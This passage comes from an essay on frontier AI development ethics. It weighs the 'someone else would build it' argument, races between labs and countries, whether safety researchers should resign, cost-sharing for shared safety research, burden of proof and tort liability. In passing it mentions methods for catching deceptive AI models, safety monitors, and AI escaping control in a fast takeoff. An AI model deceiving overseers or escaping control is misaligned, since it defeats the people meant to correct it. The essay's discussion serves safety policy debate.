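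In a second post, Mowshowitz called the new policy a plan of action rather than a set of commitments, since Anthropic can change it at any time. Mowshowitz also endorsed a test from the AI policy analyst Peter Wildeford, who said that Anthropic's experiment in voluntary self-governance has largely failed if the company won't follow its own recommendations for the industry even while it is in the lead. Anthropic's promise about being in the lead is supposed to pass this test, but it may never apply if the top developers are nearly tied.

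Both companies' leaders still describe an absolute limit. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI couldn't be built safely. OpenAI's leaders, according to Free Press Journal, would give up on superintelligence if building it meant people would lose control of the future. Neither statement includes a level of risk at which the company would stop, so a leader who remained optimistic could keep building at almost any level of danger.

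Anthropic could instead make a smaller promise it could keep. It could commit to delaying any highly capable model by up to three months, whatever its rivals are doing, if it can't yet argue that catastrophic risk is contained. Outside evaluators could check whether it had waited, and Anthropic wouldn't need to know anything about its competitors. The three-month maximum would also limit how much the company could lose, unlike the old promise to pause. Three months wouldn't be enough to solve a hard safety problem, but it could be enough to investigate a warning sign and tell other developers about it. A company can also pause and stay near the front. OpenAI says that pausing training and evaluation of its most capable models in September put it at a real competitive disadvantage, but in late November it was still almost level with Anthropic and Google.

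## If someone else would build it anyway, is it acceptable to build it or to help?

Anthropic dropped its promise to pause because it expected less careful developers to carry on without it. Many people in the industry reason the same way about their own jobs. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, describes safety researchers who feel trapped between being replaced by less conscientious people if they stop and possibly taking part in enormous harm if they continue.

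Written out in full, the argument from replaceability goes like this:

1. If we don't build this system, someone else will build it about as soon.
2. Their system will be at least as dangerous as ours.
3. It is wrong to build something only if building it makes things go worse than not building it.
4. So it isn't wrong for us to build this system.

A critic can deny either of the two predictions or reject the moral claim that follows them. Even if the argument works, it shows only that building is permissible, not that anyone should hurry. A company that thinks it *ought* to build has to show that its system would be safer, or better used, than the one the world would get instead.

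### Would others build it just as soon?

People are rarely completely replaceable. If a company takes three months to fill a researcher's job and the new person does 90% as much, the company loses about a fifth of the work the first researcher would have done over two years. If the new person came from another AI company, the industry still has one fewer researcher. These losses are small for companies with thousands of employees.

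Companies are not fully replaceable either. *Against racing to AGI* cites the argument that catching up with the frontier is easier than advancing it, partly because a follower can train its model on the leader's outputs. A leader that stops therefore leaves its rivals with less to copy. If one company stopped in 2026, at least two others would remain near the front, so the delay might be short. In Gan's model, though, restraint by one of three labs lowered the risk considerably, which couldn't happen if the other two made up for everything it stopped doing.

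Some people think AI is inevitable because it is so valuable. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, replies that people often hold back from valuable technologies. American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection was killing about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Hardly any countries pursue human cloning or genetically modifying babies, even though doing so might make them more competitive and no explicit international agreement stops them. Progress can be slow even when nobody objects. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mold affected bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939.

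These cases show that laws and social disapproval can hold back a technology in many countries at once. They are weak evidence about what happens when one developer stops and several well-funded rivals carry on. The prediction that someone else would build it anyway is therefore fairly good if a single company in today's race stops, but poor if the whole industry does.

### Does it pay to race?

Developers can race one another even if racing is a mistake for all of them. Grace illustrates this with a game in which two players each decide whether to spend 1 unit to build a weapon. If only one builds, that player takes the other's 10 units. If building is safe, each player should build regardless of what the other does. But if building is certain to destroy everything both players have, neither should build, even if the other is about to.

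In between, suppose there is a 50% chance of destruction if anyone builds. Your average payoffs are:

| | Rival doesn't build | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| You don't build | 0 | −10 |
| You build | −1 | −6 |

With Grace's numbers, your best choice is now to do whatever your rival does if the chance of destruction is between 45% and 90%. Below that range, building is better regardless of what your rival does, and above it, holding back is.

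The argument for racing based on the 90% figure assumes that a second builder adds no danger. A second project can add enough danger to leave even the people who run it worse off. If each builder has an independent 50% chance of destroying everything, and you value destruction at −20 and defeat at −10, then staying out when a rival builds is worth −15 to you and joining in is worth −16.

Grace also made a spreadsheet in which two developers, you and a rival, divide their effort between safety and speed. In one example, your rival puts everything into speed. You have an even chance of winning if you do the same, and no chance if you put everything into safety. Half of your safety work carries over to your rival. An AI built without safety work has a 7% chance of causing doom and another 7% chance of locking in a mediocre future. Your rival is also a little more likely than you to waste a good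 outcome.

In the model you should go as slowly as possible, even though its assumptions seem to favor racing. Counting utopia as 1 and extinction as 0, racing is worth roughly 0.86 and pure safety work 0.91. But this result is sensitive to the model's inputs. If none of your work carried over, pure safety work would be no better than racing. If the futures your rival controlled were worth a tenth less than Grace assumes, racing would be slightly better than pure safety work, and splitting your effort evenly would be better than either. Grace warns that the models are crude and claims only that the right speed isn't obvious.

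### What does the winner get?

The case for racing also assumes that the winner gains a lasting advantage. Scott Alexander points out in *Most Technologies Aren't Races* that nobody won lasting power by being first with electricity, cars or computers. Edison got rich, but every developed country now has electricity. Nuclear weapons were different because a country either had them or didn't. Alexander thinks AI is more like the stealth bomber, because a country that is two years behind has a slightly worse version.

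Alexander's exception is a "fast takeoff", in which an AI improves itself so quickly that a six-month lead becomes an overwhelming one overnight. But nobody would have time to find and fix the faults in such an AI, so alignment also matters most in this case. Alexander complains that some people treat AI as an ordinary technology when someone raises safety, but as a winner-take-all race when someone proposes a delay.

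Alexander wrote this before GPT-5 existed and was skeptical of fast takeoffs. They look more likely now that AI is speeding up AI research. If progress has doubled in speed, a three-month lead now covers as much progress as a six-month lead used to. That is still far from an overnight victory, but a developer has more reason than before to care about a short lead.

*Against racing to AGI*, by the philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, deals with countries instead of companies. The case for racing, as they set it out, has four assumptions:

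- AGI is feasible soon.
- Controlling it before anyone else gives a country a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate everybody else.
- A country's security depends on who gets that advantage.
- Some other country is racing or is likely to.

They doubt that being first would be enough. If AI improves in steps, a country at step 30 might dominate one at step 15 but not one at step 29. A country falling behind could steal the leader's model, sabotage its data centers or even bomb them. A very fast takeoff might produce a larger lead, but it would also make the leader more likely to lose control of its AI, in which case no country would have the advantage.

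After lowering the value of winning and raising the cost of a shared race, they arrive at these payoffs:

| | Rival doesn't race | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| You don't race | 3 | 0 |
| You race | 3 | 1 |

The philosophers conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, since it gains nothing against a rival that holds back. But on these numbers racing is never worse than restraint, and it is better if the rival races. The philosophers don't say what a country should do if its rival is certain to race. They argue that no rival is certain to race, and that a country that races makes its rival more likely to do the same.

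So their case depends on how much one side's restraint influences the other. With these payoffs, if the rival has a 90% chance of racing when you race, restraint is better only if it would lower that chance below 60%. They also acknowledge that extinction could be much worse than losing to a rival. If a shared race were worth −1 instead of 1, restraint would be better against a rival that raced and no worse against one that didn't.

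In 2025 they didn't think countries were racing to AGI yet, because governments were investing little in frontier systems, researchers still moved between countries, and many leading models were open-weight. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) still find that China doesn't appear bent on racing to superintelligence. They quote President Trump's slogan, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and warn that at most one side can win, and it might not be the United States. Moonshot published the weights of its best model in November, which fits their view of China, since a country in an all-out race would probably keep such a model to itself.

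The companies are racing in a more ordinary sense, for customers, money and influence. Anthropic can be right that OpenAI will overtake it if it slows down, even if an American politician is wrong that China is about to dominate the world.

### Would AI end up in worse hands?

A developer that can't stop AI from being built may still care who builds it. Amodei writes that not building AI either deprives humanity of the benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers." He feels the loss of benefits personally, because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

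If Anthropic alone had never built a frontier model, AI would have ended up mainly in the hands of OpenAI and Google. Amodei's warning makes more sense if every developer in a democracy stops, because Chinese companies are close enough behind to take the lead fairly quickly. That is a good reason for someone in a democracy to keep building while China does, but Anthropic needs a further argument for being one of the builders. Bengio, the deep learning pioneer, complains that each American company claims to be the only one that would use AI morally, and at most one of them can be right.

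Alexander worries less about who wins. He argues that a ruler would have little reason to oppress anyone if an aligned superintelligence made almost everything abundant, and he thinks Xi Jinping would be decent enough to let people enjoy that abundance. This relies heavily on one person's character. Some rulers persecute people out of ideology or a wish to dominate, and abundance wouldn't necessarily change that.

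Amodei's concern is therefore reasonable, but it matters most if the winner can control its AI. It is also a better reason to keep a lead than to go as fast as possible. Amodei thought slowing AI made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He now calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and thinks using an extra year or two to study alignment could greatly reduce the risk.

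### A job at a weapons laboratory

The best-known example of someone deciding whether to do harmful work that another person would do anyway comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in Smart and Williams's *Utilitarianism* (1973). George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find work. His health is poor, his wife has to support the family, and the strain is hurting their small children. An older chemist can get him a well-paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, the job will go to a man without those scruples, who will probably advance the research faster.

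A consequentialist, who judges acts by their results, would tell George to take the job, because his family would be better off and the weapons would probably arrive later. Williams expected many readers to doubt that this is right. *Utilitarianism and Integrity* (2021), a set of lecture notes from Pomona College, separates two of his objections. The first is that utilitarianism makes George responsible for what the other chemist would do, as though George were doing it himself. The second is that it threatens his *integrity*, because it requires him to give up a commitment central to his life whenever someone else's plans make doing so useful. Taking the job would make developing weapons George's own project rather than the other chemist's.

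A chemist who doesn't mind making weapons has no reason of integrity to refuse, but he still has a reason to avoid complicity. On the complicity view, people who knowingly help with a wrong share responsibility for it even if it would have happened without them. A getaway driver can't excuse himself by pointing out that the robbers had another driver. If building dangerous AI at the present speed is wrong, an engineer who helps is partly responsible, even if many others would take the job. But someone whose work mainly stops the AI from doing harm might not be complicit at all.

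Consequences matter on both views. In Williams's companion example, a captain will shoot twenty prisoners unless a visitor named Jim shoots one of them. Williams accepted that Jim should perhaps do it but denied that this was obvious. A safety researcher who could lower the chance of human extinction by one percentage point would save 80 million lives on average, so the case for taking part would be stronger than George's. But it is hard to know whether the researcher's work would have that effect.

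The comparison with George also fails because he helps the world by being worse at the job than the man who would replace him. An engineer who joins an AI company to make its models more capable can't count on being worse than a replacement, since the company hires and promotes people for being good at that work. A safety researcher hopes to be good at the job, and the question is whether the benefits of the research outweigh whatever help it gives the race.

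Consequentialism doesn't have to excuse weapons research. *Ethics of Chemical Weapons Research* (Schummer, 2018) concludes that such research is wrong by utilitarian standards as well as by duty-based theories. Williams's story is about which of two chemists takes a job, but refusing in real life can also affect colleagues, students and laws.

### "It makes no difference"

In the paper *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*, the philosopher Jonathan Glover (1975) examined the excuse "if I don't do it, someone else will." He noted that most people probably wouldn't take it very seriously, but that it is very hard to refute if only consequences count. He distinguished it from other arguments for ignoring a single person's act, such as the claim that the act's effect is too small to matter.

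Glover answered the claim about small effects with a story in which a hundred armed bandits raid a village and each eats one villager's lunch. They later feel guilty, so the next time each bandit takes a single bean from each of the hundred bowls. No villager can notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit believes he has harmed nobody, but the villagers still have no lunch. Glover concluded that we should count each person's share of the harm even when it is too small to notice.

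This applies to a large company. If 5,000 employees together add one percentage point to the chance that everyone dies, each adds two in a million on average. With eight billion people alive, that is 16,000 expected deaths per employee.

The bandits' story doesn't refute replaceability, though. A bandit could still say that if he hadn't taken his bean, a friend would have. A consequentialist can answer him only by looking for effects that the excuse leaves out, and Glover thought there were some. When one person refuses to go along, others feel less pressure to go along. According to lecture notes from Pomona College (2021), he also discussed the danger that people would excuse terrible behavior with bad arguments about making no difference, and whether to keep the idea secret from most people for that reason. AI companies' staff and critics already discuss the excuse openly, so it is too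 late to keep it secret in AI.

The excuse can also fail for a group even when it is true for each member. If a hundred people could do a job and each knows the others would take it, each can truthfully say that refusing would change nothing. But if they all refused, the work would stop. The forum post *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs* applies this point to career advice. It argues that organizations should stop recommending jobs at AI companies, because stopping could change the minds of a whole community. Whether someone else would do the work is therefore a poor guide for anyone whose choice many others will hear about.

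### Rotblat leaves the bomb project

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, joined the Manhattan Project because of the race with Germany and left when that race ended. In Rotblat (1985), *Leaving the bomb project*, he recalls convincing himself that the Allies needed a bomb to deter Germany from using one. He never intended anyone to drop it, even on Germany.

Rotblat was uneasy well before he left. He recalled that in March 1944 the project's director, General Leslie Groves, said at dinner that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat also came to doubt that Germany was close enough to a bomb to justify his being there. In an interview quoted in the biography *Joseph Rotblat*, he said he stayed because he couldn't be sure the Germans wouldn't find a shortcut. Toward the end of 1944, he learned that they had abandoned their bomb project long before, and he resigned.

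Rotblat was the only scientist to leave the Manhattan Project on moral grounds once it was clear that Germany would fail to build a bomb, according to *Retrospective*, Holdren's obituary of him in *Science*. Rotblat's essay gives several reasons why his colleagues stayed. Many were curious whether the bomb would work and wanted to leave the debate about its use until after the test. Others hoped it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Some agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. He thought most were content to let others decide how to use their work.

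Ending the war with Japan was a reason to stay that didn't depend on a German bomb, so we can't conclude that everyone who stayed had used Germany as an excuse. But a project that people join because of a race can continue after the race ends. By then it has a staff, a budget and a nearly finished product, and people find new reasons to keep going.

As the replaceability argument predicts, Rotblat's departure didn't prevent the Trinity test the following July. But *Rotblat* (2009), a post on a blog about the history of Pugwash, the disarmament movement he helped to found, recounts that officials had a thick file accusing him of spying and barred him from telling fellow scientists why he was leaving. We therefore don't know how many would have followed him if he had been free to explain his reasons.

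An AI researcher is unlikely to get news as clear as Rotblat's. Germany was the only rival he feared, whereas an American company that learned China wasn't racing would still face other American companies. But researchers can copy his habit of checking whether his original reason still held. Someone who joined an AI company because of China should be able to say what evidence about China would make them leave.

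### Leaving Anthropic in 2026

Jacob Coxon worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data. In September 2026 he resigned and left the industry. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) quotes him as writing, "Neither company is acting responsibly." He thought many people at OpenAI hadn't grasped how much was at stake, while people at Anthropic understood it well but believed they had to build superintelligence themselves because nobody else would act responsibly.

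Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate for the pressure it was under, as The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* explains, but he didn't claim it was fake. He also rejected the idea that a company can justify rushing just by showing that its rivals are worse. In his post, quoted in Financial Express' *‘I resigned from Anthropic’* (2026), he argued that trying to solve alignment in a hurry should require extraordinary confidence that there is no better way forward.

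Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with much of this and stayed. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. He said Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to get one. He thought the risk from current models was low but worried about what they might help to build.

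Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, also agreed with some of Coxon's claims. According to Nolan, Marks said that companies keep building because of commercial pressure as well as fear of less responsible competitors. The argument that someone else would build it anyway can't justify everything a company does for money. If Anthropic would move just as fast without a reckless rival, the rival isn't its real reason for moving at that speed.

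Coxon and Hubinger agree on much of the evidence, and they may both have made the right choice because their jobs were different. Coxon's work helped make models more capable, so by leaving he withdrew some help from a race he thought was wrong. Hubinger's work is meant to make models safer. If he left and someone worse took over, the models might be just as powerful but less safe.

But people who stay can't apply the replaceability argument only to capabilities work. If someone else would do the company's capabilities work equally well, someone else might also do its safety work equally well, and then staying achieves little. The most plausible reply is that many talented people want to build powerful models, while far fewer are both able and determined to find out whether those models are dangerous. That was probably true a few years ago, but it is less obvious at a company that attracts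 as many safety-minded applicants as Anthropic.

Money makes it harder to judge these decisions from outside. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Coxon left two months before any of his equity would have vested, so he gave up a lot to say what he did. Employees who stay may become rich when Anthropic goes public, so they should be suspicious of arguments for keeping their jobs. That doesn't make them wrong, and Hubinger's estimate is unlikely to help the share price.

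### Should safety researchers leave?

In October, Yoshua Bengio called on people who put safety first to leave the frontier companies (Bengio, 2026, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*). He admits that there are real reasons to stay, especially far better access to information and resources. But he argues that the companies' safety work isn't slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicts with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He recalls that he ignored warnings about his own research for years because he wanted to keep doing work he loved.

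Bengio rejects the claim that America must beat China, or one company another, because he thinks none of them is prepared to build AI safely. If he is right that they are all equally unprepared, a company gains nothing by rushing to finish first. Besides giving moral advice, he is recruiting researchers for LawZero, a nonprofit he founded that is trying to build AI that is safe by design. He writes that Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to its work. An alternative like this helps the world only if it succeeds or influences the leading companies.

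A walkout by safety staff could raise or lower the risk of a catastrophe. Suppose, for illustration, that it would raise a company's chance of causing one from 10% to 12%, unless it shocked governments into acting, in which case the chance would fall to 5%. The walkout would then reduce the expected risk only if it had more than about a 29% chance of getting governments to act. A capabilities engineer's resignation needs much less public effect to be worthwhile, because it doesn't remove anyone who was making the models safer.

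Anthropic's Holden Karnofsky defends the other choice, arguing that a frontier company can make safety measures cheap enough for its rivals to adopt. Joe Carlsmith, who wrote influential reports on the danger of power-seeking AI, joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help design Claude's character and the document that describes it (Carlsmith, 2025, *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*). Only someone working with the company can help write that document before the model is trained, though outsiders can criticize it. If Claude's character affects the behavior of much more powerful models, a few people in this job could have an unusually large influence.

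*Several promising software engineers have asked me*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues against joining an AI company even to do safety research. Its author thinks the companies' main product is research that hastens superhuman AI, that none of them is on track to solve the hard problems, and that newcomers misunderstand how the companies set their priorities. The argument goes too far if it means that no safety researcher does any good inside a company, since methods such as cheap misuse detection have already spread to rivals. It is stronger against the hope that a researcher could stop a launch.

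People can also leave an AI company and still work on safety. Benton chose METR because he doubts that governments will agree to restrain AI while nobody outside the companies can see what is happening inside them. Employees can also organize without resigning. Nolan reports that more than 1,300 people at frontier companies signed a letter in July calling for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development.

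Anyone making this decision could look for evidence on a few questions:

| Question | Favors staying | Favors leaving |
|---|---|---|
| Does the work change what the company does? | It has delayed a launch or fixed a serious flaw | Managers mostly use it to get launches approved |
| Who would take over? | Nobody, or someone less careful | Someone about as careful |
| Does it need inside access? | It depends on unreleased models or training decisions | Outside evaluators could do it nearly as well |
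| Can staff speak freely? | They can criticize the company in public | They have to stay silent or defend it |
| What do resignations achieve? | The company carries on with less careful staff | Colleagues, rivals or governments change course |

The answers so far are mixed. Hubinger and Marks said publicly that their employer's technology might kill everyone, which Rotblat's colleagues could not have done. Coxon's post had more than 115 million views when Axios interviewed him the next day. Within a week, OpenAI promised to admit embedded evaluators, but the Hugging Face attack was already putting pressure on the company, so we can't tell how much Coxon contributed.

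The evidence is clearest for people like Coxon, who think the race is reckless and whose work speeds it up. They are the easiest to replace, but their leaving also does the least harm to safety. For safety researchers, a lot depends on whether anyone acts on their findings. A researcher who stays could write down now which ignored warning or broken promise would make them resign, and give a copy to a friend outside the company.

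## Who should do and pay for safety work?

When a company publishes a cheap way to catch deceptive AI models, its rivals can use the method for free, and everyone else becomes a little safer. But the company alone pays the researchers and gives up computing power it could have used for its next model.

Safety work that any developer can use is roughly what economists call a public good, because one developer's use leaves just as much for the others and it is hard to stop anyone from benefiting. Markets tend to supply too little of such goods. Suppose a safety project would cost $50 million and be worth $20 million to each of five developers. If they split the cost, each would come out $10 million ahead. But a developer paying for the project alone would lose $30 million, and each would do best if the other four paid. If the project were worth only $5 million to each developer, the total benefit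 to the five would be $25 million, so they wouldn't fund it even as a group, although it might be worth billions to the rest of the world.

Companies pay for safety that their customers want. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) gives the example of self-driving cars, which people are unlikely to buy unless they are both capable and safe. Companies underinvest most in work that mainly protects people who aren't their customers, such as research on how to keep control of very powerful systems.

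A developer also has to make its own system safe, and that duty is harder to share. In *Partial Compliance Theory*, Kugelberg and Stemplowska describe how a group can divide the work of helping people, as in a rescue, while each member has a complete duty not to harm anyone. By the same reasoning, each developer is fully responsible for assuring the safety of its own system. Developers and governments can still divide the cost of work that helps everybody, such as new methods, public tests and outside evaluators.

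### Four ways to divide the cost

Suppose five parties have to raise $100 million a year for shared safety research. They could divide the bill according to who creates the risk, who profits from AI or who is most able to pay, or they could pay equal shares. These made-up figures, in millions of dollars, show how much the choice matters:

| Principle | Leading company | Follower | Open-weight developer | Government | Academic group |
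|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those who create the risk | 40 | 20 | 30 | 10 | 0 |
| Those who profit | 60 | 25 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Those most able to pay | 30 | 10 | 5 | 55 | 0 |
| Equal shares | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

Charging for risk is the only one of these methods that lets a developer pay less by being more careful. The leader pays a lot because it makes AI more capable than it has been before. The follower pays for its own system and for the pressure it puts on the leader. A developer that releases its weights adds risk because it can't take them back if someone finds a dangerous use for them. A government might be charged for building military systems or urging companies to go faster, and an academic group for publishing ways to make AI more capable. But nobody can measure these contributions to risk well, and developers would dispute them.

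Profits are easier to measure, but they can be a poor guide to responsibility. The open-weight developer in the example creates 30% of the risk but pays only 5% of the bill because it gives its model away, and much of the profit may go to businesses that run the model on their own computers. A company can also lose money for years while building very powerful systems, so a charge based on revenue would probably work better than one based on profit.

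The government is best able to pay for safety work because it can raise taxes. The leading developer is best able to do most of it, because its staff can study unreleased models and change how it trains them. Academics have less computing power, but they can be more independent and work on problems that won't help anyone's next product.

Equal shares don't require measuring risk or profit. They might suit Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which are nearly tied, but they make little sense when one party is a university department.

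These principles conflict less if one party pays for the work and another does it. A government could charge developers according to the computing power they use for training, which is a rough measure of risk, and give the money to academics and public institutes. It could also require the leading companies to let those researchers study their models. Taxpayers should probably cover part of the cost, since they benefit from both AI and its safety. The main weakness of this arrangement is that a government can't easily charge foreign developers.

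### What if the others don't pay?

Suppose five developers each owe 20 units of shared safety work and two of them do nothing. The other three could do their 20 units each, leaving 40 undone, or do about 33 each to make up the difference. Philosophers call the second option "taking up the slack", which means doing more than one's fair share because others are not doing theirs.

The philosopher Liam Murphy argues in *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory* (2000) that the three careful developers owe only their original shares. In his view, everyone who is able to help people shares the duty to do so, and each person has to do a fair part. If someone refuses, those who have done their part shouldn't have to take on that person's share too. This limit applies to the size of the sacrifice, so the careful developers might have to change what they do after the others default, but not give up more overall.

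Critics reply that the people who need help didn't cause the problem either. *fair shares and others responsibilities* (2008), a philosophy blog post, argues that they shouldn't have to suffer for other people's moral failings, and that their suffering would be far worse than the extra burden on a helper.

Kugelberg and Stemplowska raise a different problem. Ten children are drowning and ten adults are nearby, so each adult should rescue one child. If one adult easily rescues all ten, the other nine have nothing left to do. Their duties have shrunk because of what someone else did, and it is hard to see why duties could shrink in this way but never grow.

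In *Justice for Earthlings*, Miller (2013) takes a position between Murphy and these critics. He agrees that justice requires only a fair share, because people who choose not to help remain responsible for the harm that results. But he thinks those who have done their share often have a *humanitarian* obligation to do more. He would blame someone who rescues one child and then refuses to go back into shallow water for another, but he doesn't think a third party may force that person to go back, though it could force someone who had done nothing.

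Miller also considers people who respond to defaulters by doing less themselves. This might be reasonable if their contribution would achieve very little without the others. A serious competitive disadvantage might also justify doing less, but only when the harm at stake isn't an injustice to its victims. An AI catastrophe would violate people's right to life, so Miller's argument doesn't let a company cut its safety work just because careful companies lose customers.

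Anja Karnein, another philosopher, agrees that it is unfair when conscientious people have to do extra work, but denies that this weakens their duty to do it. Karnein separates what they owe the victims from what their fellow helpers owe them, and thinks the unfairness could instead affect how much compensation is owed by those who didn't do their share. Finley (2023), in *Slack Taking and Burden Dumping*, largely agrees and argues that these defaulters wrong both the people they fail to help and those who have to do their work.

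A company that hasn't done its share of safety work might reply that its help wouldn't have reduced anyone else's workload. In one of Finley's examples, six children are drowning and three swimmers can each save two easily but no more than three. One swimmer saves three and the others save none. If only one of the idle swimmers had helped, the two helpers would still have had to save three each, so each idle swimmer can say that joining in wouldn't have spared the first swimmer any effort. Finley answers that both still contributed to the unfair result, much as each voter helps to elect a candidate who wins by thousands of votes. So a careless AI company can't excuse itself by pointing out that other companies are careless too.

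### Can a careful developer make up for a careless one?

In climate policy, one country can at least partly make up for another's shortfall by cutting its own emissions further, because a ton of carbon dioxide does about the same damage wherever it is emitted. *A Changing Moral Climate* argues that capable countries should make these extra cuts. *Stepping in for the Polluters?* accepts that this is unfair but denies that the unfairness is a decisive objection.

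AI is different if a single failure can harm everyone. Suppose a careful developer has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe and a careless one has an independent 20% chance. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then 21.6%. If the careful developer makes its own system perfectly safe, that chance falls only to 20%. If it instead develops a method that cuts the careless developer's risk by a quarter, the chance falls to 16.7%.

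A careful developer can make up for safety work that other companies neglect only by doing work that affects those companies' systems. It could publish cheaper safeguards, pay for tests that anyone can use, warn rivals about a dangerous training technique or support laws that bind them. It still has to make its own model safe, but improving that model's safety beyond a certain point does much less good.

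*The Struggle for Climate Justice in a Non-Ideal World* (Caney, 2016) sets out six responses when others fail to do their part on climate change. They include settling for a less ambitious target, asking willing countries to do more, and changing the incentives of those who don't do their part. For AI, a less ambitious target would mean accepting a higher chance of catastrophe. Changing incentives looks relatively more useful for AI than for climate change, because extra care by one developer can't make up for another's recklessness.

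The moral argument for extra work is also stronger for AI developers than for strangers at a pond. A frontier developer's own progress puts pressure on its rivals and may give them something to copy, so it isn't a bystander. It would also be among the victims of a global catastrophe. Extra safety work mostly takes money, computing power and time, while a rescuer may risk her life. Even so, writers who defend taking up the slack don't usually think the duty is unlimited, and a company that goes bankrupt funding shared research can't do any more of it.

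Careful developers may worry that doing more will encourage others to do less. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen raised this problem about aid, arguing that people are more tempted not to contribute if everyone knows that conscientious people will make up the shortfall. Finley replies that those who don't contribute are still acting wrongly, but doesn't try to settle whether the temptation is real. A government could address the problem by charging every developer later and subtracting what each had already spent on shared research. A careful developer could then do the work while it is still useful without permanently paying its rivals' share.

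That arrangement would still fail if an AI killed everyone. Courts and governments can make the people at fault pay compensation after most accidents, but in that case nobody would be left to collect it.

### Who should have to prove that a system is safe or dangerous?

The burden of proof also determines who pays for safety research. If a developer has to show that its system is safe before launching it, the developer has to pay for the evidence. If a launch can go ahead unless someone else shows that the system is dangerous, regulators and outside researchers need the money, skill and access to find the problem.

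The choice between the two rules matters most when the evidence is unclear, as it was after Anthropic tested its models' knowledge of biology. Only one of them would stop a launch because of an ambiguous result.

Suppose 100 AI systems are proposed for launch and five are dangerous. Developers can argue convincingly that 60 of the safe systems are safe, but they also make a convincing safety argument, by mistake, for one of the dangerous ones. Outsiders can argue convincingly that two of the dangerous systems are dangerous, but they also wrongly condemn three of the safe ones.

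| Rule | Safe systems launched | Dangerous systems launched |
|---|---|---|
| Others must show danger | 92 of 95 | 3 of 5 |
| The developer must show safety | 60 of 95 | 1 of 5 |

Requiring the developer to prove safety prevents two more dangerous launches but blocks 32 more safe ones. The requirement is worthwhile if a dangerous launch does more than 16 times as much harm as blocking a safe system. That is unlikely for a slightly better spelling checker, but very likely for a system that could kill millions of people. The requirement should therefore become stricter as the possible harm grows.

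There are good practical reasons to put the burden of showing safety on a frontier developer. It knows how it trained the system, can run tests that outsiders can't, and controls the launch date. The burden would also give it a reason to invest in better ways of showing safety, since those would let it launch sooner. But somebody independent has to judge the developer's safety argument, because the developer will want to believe it.

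The rule would affect developers differently. An open-weight developer would have to consider what people could do after changing the model and removing its safeguards. A large company could more easily afford to prepare a long safety argument than a follower with less money, so the rule might protect the leader from competition. Publicly funded tests would reduce that advantage. An academic group studying a small model should need far less proof, though it might need as much if it trained a frontier system.

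### Why "everyone does it" is a weak defense

Negligence law usually puts the burden of proof on the injured person, who has to show that a company failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the injury. An AI company might defend itself by showing that it took the same precautions as its rivals. An American court dealt with a similar defense nearly a century ago.

In March 1928, two tugs, the *Montrose* and the *T.J. Hooper*, were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale struck off the New Jersey coast. Two barges sank. The weather bureau broadcast forecasts twice a day, but neither tug had a working radio receiver. The sets on board belonged to the masters, and the tugs' owner neither supplied nor checked them. Four other tows had taken shelter behind the Delaware Breakwater, and witnesses from some of them said the morning forecast had helped them decide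 to do so. The evening forecast was worse, and the master of the *Montrose* admitted he would have taken shelter if he had heard a forecast like that.

Only one company routinely equipped its tugs with receivers, so the owner could say that it had followed normal practice. Judge Learned Hand, writing for the appeals court in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), rejected this defense. He wrote that reasonable care is usually the same as common practice, but a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a new device. Some precautions are so important that "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission." The court held the tugs liable, but for only half the damages for the barges themselves, because the barges had also been unfit for the voyage.

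In a race, this reasoning would stop careless developers from setting the legal standard just by being numerous. If a company's AI agent caused harm that a standard monitor would have caught, the company couldn't escape liability merely by showing that its rivals didn't use the monitor either.

Receivers were also cheap and reasonably reliable, which made it easier for Hand to say that the tugs should have had them. A probe that detects misuse for about 1% of the cost of running a model is a fairly close comparison. The comparison doesn't hold for protection against the best state hackers, which RAND doubts any company can provide alone. A careful developer that makes a safety measure cheaper may therefore increase the legal risk for rivals that go without it. This is another way to make up for the safety work rivals don't do, without persuading them to care.

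The tug case was easier to prove than many AI cases would be. Everyone knew what a weather forecast was for, and a witness said a forecast would have changed his decision. After an AI causes harm, the victim may not be able to find out which test would have revealed the problem. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan proposes that courts borrow the "malfunction doctrine" from product liability, which can let someone use the failure itself to argue that a product was defective, without identifying the exact flaw. This would shift some of the burden to the company that knows how the system works.

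### Liability alongside regulation

Liability makes the people who create a risk pay for it, at least when a court can trace the harm to them. LawAI, a legal research organization, points out in a post that liability doesn't require everyone to agree in advance about how dangerous AI is. A company that thinks the danger is tiny will expect to pay very little, but if it is wrong, it pays for the damage.

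In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) argues that liability should be the main way to control frontier AI because it addresses this problem directly. Weil was responding to three writers who thought liability should mostly fill gaps until regulators could act.

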